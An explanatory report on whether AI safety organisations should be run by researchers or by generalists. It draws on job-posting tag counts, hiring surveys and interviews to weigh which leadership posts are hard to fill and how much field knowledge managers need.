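# Should AI safety organisations be led by researchers or by generalists?

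## What counts as a generalist or a research background, and which leadership jobs are in question?

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as checking whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended, and work on the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI.

People who disagree about whether researchers or generalists should lead AI safety organisations often have different organisations and jobs in mind. Many current leaders began as researchers. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, found that employers seldom listed research among the main skills for leadership posts, and concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. Others answer that an organisation whose product is research needs a leader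 who can tell good research from bad.

### The organisations

Research nonprofits publish technical findings. METR, for example, measures what advanced AI models can do, and Redwood Research develops ways of using a model safely even if the model is working against the people who run it. Field-building groups bring people, money and institutions into AI safety. MATS, a training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks, and Constellation runs a shared office in Berkeley. Policy and campaign groups try to change what governments do, some through research (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and some through public pressure (PauseAI, ControlAI). Governments also have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

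The term "AI safety organisation" has loose boundaries. The Center for AI Safety does research, supports research by others, and in 2023 published a statement on extinction risk that hundreds of professors signed. The large AI companies also employ safety researchers, but the dispute does not extend to who should run Google.

An expert leader is someone who has practised the core work of the organisation they lead, such as a doctor who runs a hospital. Who counts as one varies between AI safety organisations because their core work differs. METR's core work is research, while ControlAI's is campaigning. A career campaigner who had never done research would therefore be an expert leader at ControlAI, but a machine learning researcher would not.

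Most of the organisations are small. By one count from September 2025, about 600 people (in full-time equivalents) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count covered 70 technical groups and 45 others, an average of about ten people each, and only eight of the technical entries had 20 or more staff. The numbers are rough because the compiler estimated them from the organisations' websites, entered one group twice, and missed people who do similar work at universities or companies without calling it AI safety.

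In April 2026 two field-building groups, Kairos and Constellation, gave an even rougher estimate of the field's size: "a few thousand" researchers and "a few hundred" people in other roles. They did not say how they had counted, and they presumably included policy researchers among the researchers, whereas the 2025 count classed them as non-technical. We therefore can't calculate a growth rate from the two figures. Some organisations are certainly growing fast, though. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, an August 2026 career review from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

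### The jobs

"Leader" can mean any of the following people, and they decide quite different things.

- A founder decides that the organisation should exist, which gap in the field it should fill and who joins first.
- A hired chief executive takes over something that somebody else started, and decides how its strategy should change, where the money goes and who gets the senior posts.
- A chief operating officer helps to settle the strategy and then decides how the organisation will carry it out, including who reports to whom, how it recruits and what it pays.
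- A chief of staff decides, on behalf of the chief executive or another senior person, whatever that person has no time for. It might be a hiring round one month and public communications the next.
- A research director decides which questions the researchers pursue and which results are good enough to publish.
- Other function heads decide within one part of the organisation: a recruiting lead chooses whom to approach and how to test them, and a head of policy chooses which officials and which bills are worth the effort.

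An organisation's top leader, the person finally responsible for all of it, is usually the chief executive or executive director, and in a young organisation is often also the founder. Titles don't reliably identify this person, though. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has both a director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an executive director, Mark Nitzberg. MATS has two executive directors. Zurek sorted job advertisements by title, counting as leadership any post with a word such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder" in its title, but excluding assistants. That rule groups the head of a single department with the person who runs the whole organisation.

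The title "research manager" causes a similar confusion because it sounds like "research director". According to 80,000 Hours, research managers plan projects, set goals, review papers and keep researchers making progress, and they need some knowledge of the research but less than the researchers have. Someone can do this job well without being the right person to choose the research agenda.

The case for a research background is strongest for the research director, and it is hard to see why a head of finance would need one. The debate is about founders and chief executives. Chief operating officers and chiefs of staff fall somewhere between, since they help set strategy or stand in for the person who does.

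### Who is a generalist?

A generalist is someone whose main experience is in management, operations, strategy, policy or communications. Someone with a research background spent most of their career producing research before taking a leadership post. That research may be technical or about policy, and the difference can matter because a scholar of export controls is no better placed than a lawyer to judge an experiment on a neural network.

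Writers on the subject use "generalist" more loosely than this. Kairos and Constellation count founders and chiefs of staff as generalists in their opening summary, then list both separately further down. In older surveys, "generalist researchers" means researchers who work across many topics, and they would count as researchers here.

Operations, where many generalists have worked, covers everything that keeps an organisation running: hiring, money, legal matters, offices, events and internal systems. Not all of this work is routine. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told 80,000 Hours for its career review *Operations management* that a conference in Puerto Rico, which was mostly an organisational achievement, had probably done more for AI safety than any single recent piece of research.

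Kairos and Constellation divide operations work into two kinds. "Hard" operations covers fields such as finance, law and human resources, where professional expertise counts most and an experienced outsider can usually do the job. "Soft" operations covers running programmes, finding and developing talent, and general roles with no fixed scope. For soft operations they want people with "context", hiring managers' term for a working knowledge of AI safety's aims, disagreements and organisations.

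One commenter on their post, who runs soft operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects, disputed this distinction and thought that a really good manager could learn the essentials of a new field in two or three weeks. One of the post's authors replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost weekly, and that newcomers can take months to make them well. The author conceded that larger organisations can define such jobs more narrowly. The same job title may therefore require much more context in an organisation of eight people than in one of 80.

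Context is different from mission alignment, which means caring about the problem the organisation exists to solve. A retired executive may worry a great deal about AI risk and still not know what METR does. Research taste is a third quality, the ability to tell which research questions and results are worth pursuing. A person can have plenty of context and little taste, and much of the argument over generalist leaders is about whether such a person can lead an organisation well enough.

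For the MATS report *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts, and sorted the people who do AI safety research into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and often originate lines of research; the report's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who learn by running one test after another and may develop excellent research taste. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but they are strongest at managing people and projects or at communicating.

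An amplifier, as MATS describes the role, is not quite the same as a generalist, because an accomplished hospital administrator with no technical knowledge would be a generalist but not an amplifier. Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report who helps to run MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers can follow a technical paper, which he would not expect of ordinary operations or communications staff. He also said that plenty of great amplifiers have no master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject.

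yams and colleagues found that most small research groups had grown up around one connector's ideas. They also found that groups with fewer than ten staff often had little need for amplifiers, because the founders could handle the management and money was short, but that the need became strong as groups approached 20 staff. If that is right, most of the technical groups in the 2025 count were still too small for a lack of managers to hurt them, though those planning to double soon will reach that size. The finding rests on interviewees' impressions, and it supports having managers somewhere in the organisation, not necessarily in charge.

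Many people, including Kidd, fit both labels. He has a doctorate in physics and was a trainee researcher in the first MATS cohort. But he had also run a university group for three or four years, and he joined the organisers of MATS for its next round. He told Into AI Safety that his research had involved less contact with people than he wanted, and he identifies "somewhat" with the amplifiers. He thinks the doctorate helped MATS with its funders, but a commenter on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) complained that almost nobody on the MATS staff was a great researcher. Kidd would count as a researcher in a survey of leaders' degrees, but probably not in a survey of their past jobs.

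### How the concern arose

The worry was first about jobs below the leadership. In 2017 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that helped to popularise AI safety. When asked what their own organisations needed, the leaders mentioned operations ten times, management 15 times and generalist researchers 20 times. In March 2018 Todd and Duda argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations was among the most valuable work anyone in the movement could do. Growth explained much of the need. Many organisations were then growing from teams of five, which can get by with few systems, to teams of 30, which cannot.

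Six years later, yams and colleagues reported that too few managers were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet demand at AI safety organisations. In November 2025 Kidd extended the complaint to the top job, arguing that the field gives researchers more status, and often more pay, than it gives founders and field-builders, and so drives away people who might have started organisations.

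In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called operations and management roles neglected. Zurek's analysis of advertisements appeared that spring. In April, Kairos and Constellation estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while programmes for other kinds of talent would train about 300. By August, 80,000 Hours was naming chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and other senior managers as the people whose absence most held back growth.

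Over eight years, the case for hiring generalists shifted from freeing up researchers' time to finding people who might become the researchers' boss. A shortage of people to do the first job does not show that generalists are needed for the second. Most of those making the case have some stake in it. Kairos and Constellation announced a residency for generalists in the post where they made the case, 80,000 Hours advises people seeking such jobs, and Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. Their testimony is still useful because they see more hiring than almost anyone else, but it is better evidence about vacancies than about who makes a good chief executive.

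### Four questions that need different evidence

Much of the confusion comes from using the answer to one question as the answer to another. Job advertisements show what employers ask for, but only for the posts they choose to advertise. Founders run many of the organisations and never applied for their jobs, so advertisements don't cover them.

Only employers can tell us which people they cannot find, but such shortages depend on supply as well as need. An organisation may search for a chief operating officer for a year because the pay is poor or few candidates know the field, and neither reason bears on whether the chief executive should have been a researcher.

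We can tell from biographies whether researchers or generalists lead these organisations now, provided we have a firm rule for classifying cases like Kidd's. But a list of current leaders is weak evidence about who ought to lead. If researchers hold most of the top posts, that may be because they are good at them, or because hardly anybody else was around when the organisations began.

The most important question is who leads well, and it is the one on which AI safety has the least evidence. Answering it requires comparing results under different kinds of leader, preferably in the same organisation before and after a change. Of the 70 technical entries in the 2025 count, 54 date from 2021 or later, so few have had time for such a change, and they have no agreed measure of success. Hospitals, universities and firms have had far more leaders and have far longer records, but they differ from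 a research nonprofit with ten staff.

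## What do advertisements for leadership posts ask for?

Zurek's main finding is that employers advertising leadership posts in AI safety ask for management skills more often than anything else and seldom list research among the main requirements. This describes the advertisements accurately, but most of the posts are probably jobs running one department, such as operations or communications, so the finding is weak evidence of what a chief executive needs.

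### How Zurek counted

Zurek, a field-builder with a master's degree in applied psychology, did the analysis during a fellowship at Constellation in early 2026. 80,000 Hours supplied data on 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations, that appeared on its job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026.

The board lists publicly advertised vacancies that 80,000 Hours finds promising, either because the job itself could help with an important problem or because it would build useful skills. Staff normally spend less than a minute deciding whether to list a job if they already know the organisation and the type of role. They warn that the board may under-represent jobs outside the US and UK, and jobs at new organisations they haven't heard of. The second gap matters here because many AI safety organisations are only a few years old.

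Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills the job needs, such as research, policy or management. Zurek's results are counts of these tags, so they depend on how well the tags fit the jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) says that sorting roles is difficult and that some of the judgements are surely wrong.

Zurek searched for leadership titles, including "President", "Vice-President", "Board", "Chief" and "Head", and found 349 posts (just under 10% of all postings) at 142 organisations. The other 398 organisations advertised no such post on the job board in three years.

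### What the tags show

| Skill tag | Leadership posts (349) | All posts (3,654) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% | 14% |
| Operations | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Policy | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Strategy | 27.2% | 12.2% (only posts after 1 June 2024) |
| Research | 8.6% | 43% |
| Information security | 6% | 18.7% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% | 20.7% |
| Data | under 1% | 2.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many posts have two or three tags. Research is the most common tag on the board as a whole, but only about 30 of the 349 leadership posts have it. Zurek had expected many leadership posts to require a technical or research background. Together, the last four tags in the table cover at most about 18% of leadership posts.

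The operations and strategy figures need some care because the board had no strategy tag until mid-2024 and listed strategy jobs under operations. The operations shares are therefore too high in both columns. Zurek had Anthropic's AI model Claude estimate the true operations share for all posts. The estimate was about 15%, but Zurek called it rough and not very reliable.

For strategy, the comparison instead understates the difference between leadership posts and posts in general. The 27.2% is a share of all 349 leadership posts, including those that appeared before the strategy tag existed, while the 12.2% leaves out the older posts. The fairer comparison is with the share of all posts that had the tag over the whole three years, which is about 8%. Roughly two-thirds of all posts appeared after the tag was introduced. If the same is true of leadership posts, about 40% of the recent ones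 have the strategy tag, and strategy may now be a more common requirement than operations.

Zurek's summary says that the combination most needed in leadership posts is management with operations, strategy or policy. Taken one at a time, these pairs are not very common:

- management and operations: 73 posts (20.9%)
- management and strategy: 57 posts (16%)
- management and policy: 54 posts (15.5%)

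A post tagged with management, operations and strategy counts under two of the pairs, so we can't add up the counts for the pairs. Depending on how many posts overlap, between a quarter and a half of the leadership posts combine management with at least one of the other three skills. This is the most common pattern, but it may well describe a minority of the posts.

Zurek also gave figures for nonprofits, the organisations the dispute is mostly about. Among 440 posts at 53 nonprofits, 46.6% had the research tag, 30% policy and 21% outreach, the board's word for communications work. Only 6.8% combined management with operations. These figures cover nonprofit jobs of every kind and level, so they don't show what nonprofits want in a leader. Zurek published no breakdown of the 349 leadership posts by type of organisation.

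The list of nonprofits is probably also incomplete. Claude was bad at sorting organisations by type, so Zurek made the list partly by hand and warned that lesser-known groups might be missing. The 440 nonprofit posts make up only 12% of the postings, whereas 80,000 Hours found that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind of AI job on its board for most of 2023 and 2024.

### What a missing tag means

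Of the 349 leadership posts, 166 lack even the management tag, including 64 of the 118 policy posts and 51 of the 124 operations posts. Some of these posts may involve managing nobody, since a "Director" of donor relations can be a lone fundraiser. But it seems very unlikely that nearly half of all heads, directors and chiefs need no management skills.

Individual listings show the same pattern. *Jobs*, a public web page whose tags seem to come from the 80,000 Hours board, includes a Head of Operations post at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The post is tagged only operations. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was looking for a researcher and a manager for its technical governance team. The researcher's post is tagged research, but the manager's is tagged only management and policy. The company Alice advertised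 for a vice president of AI security research, a post tagged strategy and management but not research.

A tag therefore marks a skill that stood out to whoever read the advertisement. Research was among the two or three most prominent requirements in 8.6% of posts, and the share in which some knowledge of research would help must be higher. Zurek also advised against reading much into the low figure, because many leadership posts might need some technical knowledge.

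### Research managers with other titles

The title search also misses most research-management jobs. Across the whole board, 148 posts have both the research and the management tag. Only about 30 of the leadership posts have the research tag, so the search must have missed at least 118 or so of the 148.

The same subtraction works for the other pairs:

| Tag combined with management | Leadership posts | All other posts |
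|---|---|---|
| Operations | 73 | 80 |
| Strategy | 57 | 47 |
| Policy | 54 | 54 |
| Research | 30 at most | 118 at least |

Most posts with the management tag (329 of 512) don't have a leadership title. In those posts, research appears alongside management more often than any of the other tags compared here, and well ahead of operations.

*Jobs* has plenty of posts that are tagged as both research and management but have titles that Zurek's search would not find. METR advertised for a "Research Stream Lead", the UK AI Security Institute for a "Sub Team Lead" for one of its red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses), and both MATS and Anthropic for a "Research Manager". Not every post with both tags is a management job, though, as they also appear on a research assistant's post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

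The combination is more common at organisations that mainly do research. At the UK AI Security Institute, 24 of 215 posts (11.2%) had both tags, compared with 4% across the whole board. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours described research management as a substantial bottleneck.

Most of these are middle-ranking jobs, and they don't show that a chief executive should be a researcher. But they do show that employers want researchers who manage, even though the 8.6% figure could suggest otherwise.

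### Who the 349 posts are for

The listings on *Jobs* give an idea of the mix of function heads and top leaders in Zurek's leadership group. By a rough count, 24 AI-related posts between 1 January and 6 March 2026 had titles that match Zurek's words. Eleven have the management tag and one has the research tag, which is fairly close to the shares in the full data.

Only one of the 24 was for someone to run a whole organisation, as director of Zurich AI Safety, a local field-building group. The others included a Head of Video and a Head of Social at the Center for AI Safety, a Director of Site Services at Constellation, a Head of Engineering at the AI company Goodfire and a Director General in a UK government department. The one with the research tag was Google DeepMind's "Chief AGI Economist", which sounds more like a senior research post than an executive one. The sample is small and covers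 two months, but if the three-year data are at all similar, few of the 349 were for top leaders.

To see how much that matters, suppose that five of 100 leadership posts are for chief executives of research nonprofits and the other 95 are for function heads.

| Invented example | Chief-executive posts that list research | Function-head posts that list research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nonprofit wants a researcher in charge | 5 of 5 | 4 of 95 | 9% |
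| No nonprofit wants a researcher in charge | 0 of 5 | 9 of 95 | 9% |

The total is 9% in both cases, about what Zurek found. Nobody could tell from it which case was the real one.

Top posts are also the most likely to be missing from the job board. Founders' jobs seldom appear there, although *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* advertised for someone to set up a new group in the city and called that person its founder.

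Employers fill other senior posts privately. 80,000 Hours often hears from organisations that would love to hire very experienced people, but thinks they may not often advertise such jobs. It also runs a headhunting service, which searches a database of more than 16,000 people for employers. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, but not how many of the searches were for leaders or how many of the employers were advertising at the same time. A job board may not capture this recruitment, and Zurek expected leadership and senior posts to be heavily under-represented in the data for the same reason.

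The proportion of senior posts varies greatly between samples. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took 69 open roles from the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The figure in Zurek's data is under 10%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the snapshot counted "Principal" as a senior title and Zurek did not. Eight organisations is also a very small sample.

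### What advertisements for top leaders say

The data include so few top posts that reading some advertisements in full is more useful. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for researchers and training programmes. In early 2025 it advertised for a chief executive to lead a staff of five. It opened the advertisement by asking for experience as a senior manager, start-up founder or executive. It called an interest in AI safety "critical", but experience of the field only "desirable".

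The detailed criteria were more demanding. An excellent candidate would have led organisations, raised money for nonprofits, managed people and projects, and handled finance and risk. The criteria also included "substantial knowledge of AI safety", which a candidate might show by, for example, publishing research or evaluating grants. Somebody choosing two or three tags for this post would probably pick management, strategy and perhaps operations, so the count would leave out knowledge of AI safety.

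AIS Brussels asked for a deep understanding of AI safety and experience of managing projects and people. ENAIS, a European network of AI safety groups, sought an executive director who could think strategically, had experience of growing organisations or communities, and was familiar with the field. The post was for 20 to 25 hours a week on a renewable six-month contract.

None of the three organisations required a research career, and all wanted someone with context. This fits Zurek's view that leadership posts suit people from varied, fairly generalist backgrounds, but all three are field-building groups. Their leaders decide whom to admit to an office or which courses to run, and don't have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing. Research nonprofits might have quite different requirements.

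### Should fewer researchers become leaders?

Zurek concluded from the tags that field-builders should look for people with generalist backgrounds to fill leadership posts, and that getting researchers to become leaders is "likely not the way to go". The first conclusion is reasonable for most of the posts in the data. Someone who hopes to run operations, communications or government relations at an AI safety organisation does not need to publish research first, and the many fellowships that train researchers do little to prepare people for these jobs.

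The second half does not follow, because what employers ask for is not evidence about who leads well. The tags also don't show who was hired. A post with the management and strategy tags could go to a former researcher who has run a team for five years or to a management consultant, and the data would look the same.

Organisations generally advertise for skills they lack. If a researcher founds a nonprofit and still runs it, the next senior hire is likely to be someone who can take charge of operations or policy. We should therefore expect few research tags in the advertisements Zurek counted whether researcher chief executives are excellent or struggling, so the scarcity of those tags is very weak evidence about how well researchers lead.

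Zurek's later essay, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026), is more cautious. It repeats the finding about management, operations, strategy and policy skills, but only as what "seems" to be most needed, and says it is unclear whether enough people have them. It reports that a few organisations have struggled for a long time to find a leader, but that no systematic data exist on whether leaders are scarce. A shortage could be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a search fails.

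*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still doubts that researchers are the best people to lead, but it bases this on a general argument that great researchers are seldom great leaders, and presents no new evidence from advertisements. Zurek had been in the field for four months at the time and acknowledged that this might have led to mistakes. The essay asks others to publish information on, among other things, how people who were never researchers come to lead nonprofits.

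Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the 3,654 postings. Zurek shared the data with a reader who asked, and hopes to repeat the exercise after a year. *Hiring landscape in AI safety*, also by Zurek, collects the public sources on hiring needs, and *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers seniority but not skills. Someone with access to the original data could pick out the advertisements for top leaders at nonprofits and separate research groups from field-builders. We would learn more from reading those advertisements in full than from counting the tags again.

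## Which leaders are hard to hire, and how much must they know about AI safety?

Employers in AI safety have most trouble hiring experienced managers who also know the field well. In most of the surveys and interviews on hiring, respondents said chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and other senior operations staff were the hardest to find, though one set of interviewees named senior researchers. Employers also disagree about how much a manager from another field has to learn about AI safety before taking a senior post, and how long that takes.

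### The posts that stay empty

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations about their hiring. These leaders found it hard to recruit great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with context. The summary gives no counts, so we can't tell whether five leaders or 30 mentioned chiefs of staff. It was a newsletter for job hunters, which may be why it reassured readers that they didn't need ten years of experience.

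Less than a year later, in its August 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours described a shortage of more senior staff. It cited two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker it didn't name. In both, organisations found senior operations and management posts hardest to fill, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, head of operations, and programme or people manager. Of these, the 2025 summary mentions only chiefs of staff, so 80,000 Hours must be drawing on newer answers or on answers it left out of the newsletter. A grantmaker hears from many organisations, but their leaders may be less frank with a funder.

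*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the April 2026 post in which Kairos and Constellation announced their residency for generalists, reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants but at most five qualified ones, and sometimes none. The post draws on two years of running training programmes and about 30 conversations with senior leaders.

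"Qualified" meant that a candidate was strongly aligned with the mission, generally competent and had meaningful context. According to a footnote, the non-research posts were mainly ones that required more context than a BlueDot course provides. The figures therefore cover jobs that are hard to fill almost by definition, and they are of little use for judging how hard it is to hire a finance manager. The organisations are also anonymous, and the number of hiring rounds is not given.

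In 2026, two managers who were themselves trying to move into AI safety ran a smaller but more detailed study. They approached about 20 organisations, mostly seeking to interview people who ran operations. They completed seven interviews, two with the same person, and received one written reply. Most of the respondents worked in field-building or governance. Several said open hiring rounds had worked badly for operations and management posts, and nearly all indicated that they usually filled such posts through personal connections. One respondent, who matches candidates with employers, said about half of the roles handled in a year were close to operations. The interviewers acknowledged that their own difficulties made them likely to see a gap.

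One interviewee, from a small, established research group, saw no shortage. The group had recently filled an operations post through a referral and didn't count such hiring among its main problems. This is consistent with the other answers, because a shortage hurts only the organisations that are currently hiring, and the well-connected ones least. A group of ten needs one head of operations and may look for one every few years, so the field could be badly short of senior managers while most of its organisations are doing fine.

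### Senior managers or senior researchers?

MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, came to a different conclusion after John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for it in late 2025, mostly about technical work. They were short of senior researchers who could supervise other people. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so even an organisation with plenty of money can't simply add junior staff. Employers therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. MATS has an interest in this question too, because it trains junior researchers and wants organisations to be able to hire them.

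These findings conflict mostly because the interviewers spoke to different people and asked different questions. MATS spoke largely to technical organisations and asked what stopped them from absorbing more researchers. Kairos and Constellation asked senior people which roles were hardest to fill, and the seven-interview study asked specifically about operations and management. A research lead with no time to supervise another junior will naturally mention a shortage of supervisors, and someone who runs operations will mention operations roles.

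The findings are also more compatible than they look, because the dozens of qualified applicants for a research post may be able to run experiments under supervision but not to supervise others. MATS's interviewees expected more demand for amplifiers, the people who manage research and turn it into action. Kairos and Constellation wrote that the supply of strong researchers was "far from solved".

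For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek read roughly three years of posts on the subject and concluded that senior researchers and senior operations staff were both scarce. For senior operations roles, employers mostly have to choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Current vacancies are consistent with this, as only 6% of the 69 open roles in *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, or about four, were suitable for people early in their careers.

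Policy organisations are short of people who have worked in government. MATS Research held only a few interviews about governance, but they suggested that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a law gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. The leaders in the 2025 survey agreed that policy experience was scarce, though they thought one to three years of it was plenty. So the senior person a policy group lacks may be neither a manager nor a researcher by training.

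The date of each source may also matter. 80,000 Hours says some philanthropists now hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. Organisations that grow quickly need recruiters, managers and financial systems all at once. Kairos, an extreme case, grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by about September, and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year.

These sources are only partly independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published information comes from a handful of people and organisations, especially MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, supports both Kairos and MATS. Some leaders probably answered more than one set of questions. The agreement about senior operations staff therefore doesn't amount to five separate confirmations, but it is still fairly convincing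 because it comes from people who hire for very different organisations.

### How much context does a senior manager need?

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior operations staff to know AI safety before they arrive.

1. They have to understand why the organisation makes its decisions. People who think AI could cause human extinction within ten years will spend money and take risks differently from people who run an ordinary charity. In a small team, a senior manager may also have to stand in for the chief executive.
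2. People work better, and enjoy the work more, when they believe in the organisation's mission and fit its culture.
3. Much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and takes time to absorb, and busy colleagues are reluctant to spend that time on training.

The first reason is the strongest of the three, and the only one about what the job requires. The second is mostly about mission alignment. The third is about the effort of training newcomers, which would be small if they learned quickly, and which some organisations already reduce with reading groups, conferences and mentoring.

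How much a leader must know about AI safety also varies between employers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed view of AI risk that affects everything it does, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, covers many subjects and has less of a shared view. A newcomer would presumably have less to learn at the think tank. 80,000 Hours adds that the requirement is lower for well-defined jobs, such as building human resources or computing systems.

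One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic questions, such as how to draw up a budget assuming that powerful AI will arrive soon. Many organisations have trained and promoted junior employees because they can't find experienced outsiders who understand their thinking.

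Several people in the seven-interview study held almost the opposite view. They thought a competent senior professional could acquire a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement, outside contacts and experience of running organisations take years or decades to build. If they are right, employers who insist on this knowledge are rejecting people for lacking what they could learn most quickly.

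The best support for this view is one organisation's hire of a senior professional with no experience of AI safety for a post in institutional engagement. The new hire learned enough within weeks and went on to make the organisation much more efficient. Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, also recruited from outside the AI safety community. Its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, had worked for the consultancy arm BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division, according to the notice for a May 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*.

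Others doubt this would often work. A commenter who used to run the AI safety group for Australia and New Zealand thought weeks would be enough only with a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. The Kairos and Constellation author who had said newcomers can take months added that they often never learn enough to do the core work, which makes hiring them an expensive risk. A reader of *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* who had mostly run educational programmes reported similar trouble with outside hires, and found many of the best staff by noticing which volunteers got things done.

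Each side is generalising from a handful of hires. Nobody seems to have followed a group of outside recruits and checked how good their decisions were after three months or a year. Hiring managers who insist on AI safety context also rarely see what an outsider would have done, so they can't easily learn from experience if they are wrong.

People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Someone who deals with ministries or large companies brings contacts and habits that AI safety organisations can't teach, and can ask colleagues technical questions. A programme manager in a small team often has to decide alone. But people sometimes disagree even about the same job. Of the interviewees who discussed research managers, one thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more because the person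 could learn the context in weeks.

How much someone must know about AI safety also depends on seniority. In the 2025 survey, several leaders told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough context for people who are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. According to the 2026 review, employers often reject experienced professionals early because they haven't shown enough understanding of the field. Both can be right, because a junior employee mostly carries out other people's decisions, while a chief operating officer helps to make them. The problem for employers is that they therefore demand the most context for the posts that suit people with long careers elsewhere.

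### Context and mission alignment

An employer who turns down an experienced outsider may doubt that the person knows or cares enough about AI safety. Lack of knowledge is easier to fix, so some interviewees in the seven-interview study put mission alignment first and expected to teach the context later. Others put professional skill first and thought most candidates would already be aligned, since people who didn't care about AI risk would be unlikely to accept the pay and uncertain prospects.

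Employers often confuse a candidate's values with familiarity with the community. In a second round of interviews by the same pair, five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test values but tested familiarity instead: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. An ambitious graduate who has read the right blogs could pass such a test while a former civil servant who is seriously worried about AI risk fails it.

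The table roughly shows which jobs need context and which need alignment. The entries on context are mostly based on employers' own accounts, while those on alignment rely more on judgement.

| Job | Context | Mission alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, law, payroll, computing | Little | Useful, seldom essential |
| Relations with outside institutions | Some, perhaps learnable in weeks | Important, because the person speaks for the organisation |
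| Programme manager or recruiting lead | A lot in a small organisation, less where the job is narrowly defined | Important |
| Research manager | Disputed, but at least some knowledge of the research | Important |
| Chief operating officer or chief of staff | A lot | Essential |
| Top leader | At least as much as the deputies | Essential |

The last row is an inference. If a chief operating officer needs context to stand in for the chief executive, the chief executive must need it too.

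Promotion complicates the first row. The former head of the Australia and New Zealand group pointed out that an accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but an organisation that fills broader jobs with people who lack context or alignment must either limit how far they can rise or accept the risk of promoting them. In a team that doubles within a year, an early operations hire could easily be running a department before anyone has thought about this choice.

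### Experienced professionals who try to get in

The second round of interviews, also from 2026, included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and seven more leaders and recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields including law, government, technology and communications. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted.

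Some of their accounts suggest that employers handle senior applicants badly. One applicant for a post managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Another had about 15 years of senior experience in digital products, but the organisations this person approached couldn't think of a use for it. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort. Five had started their own projects instead, and three had won grants or paid fellowships.

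Prejudice about other sectors may contribute to the difficulty of hiring leaders. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. They replied that public health staff, like people at a start-up, almost always make decisions with too little information and money.

These accounts probably make the route look worse than it is. Most of the professionals came forward because of the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, and anyone who had found a job easily had less reason to reply. The interviewers also didn't separate the people who had succeeded from those who were still trying.

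One employer received 670 applications for a special-projects post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 applicants in each round looked ready to advance. Kairos and Constellation's figure of "0-5" is much lower, probably because it counts qualified candidates rather than promising applications. Another employer found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled at setting priorities and working independently. Some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

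Some outsiders fail to get hired because they are weaker than they look on paper, and others probably because employers misjudge them. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting experience from outside the field. Nobody knows which problem is more common, because organisations never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

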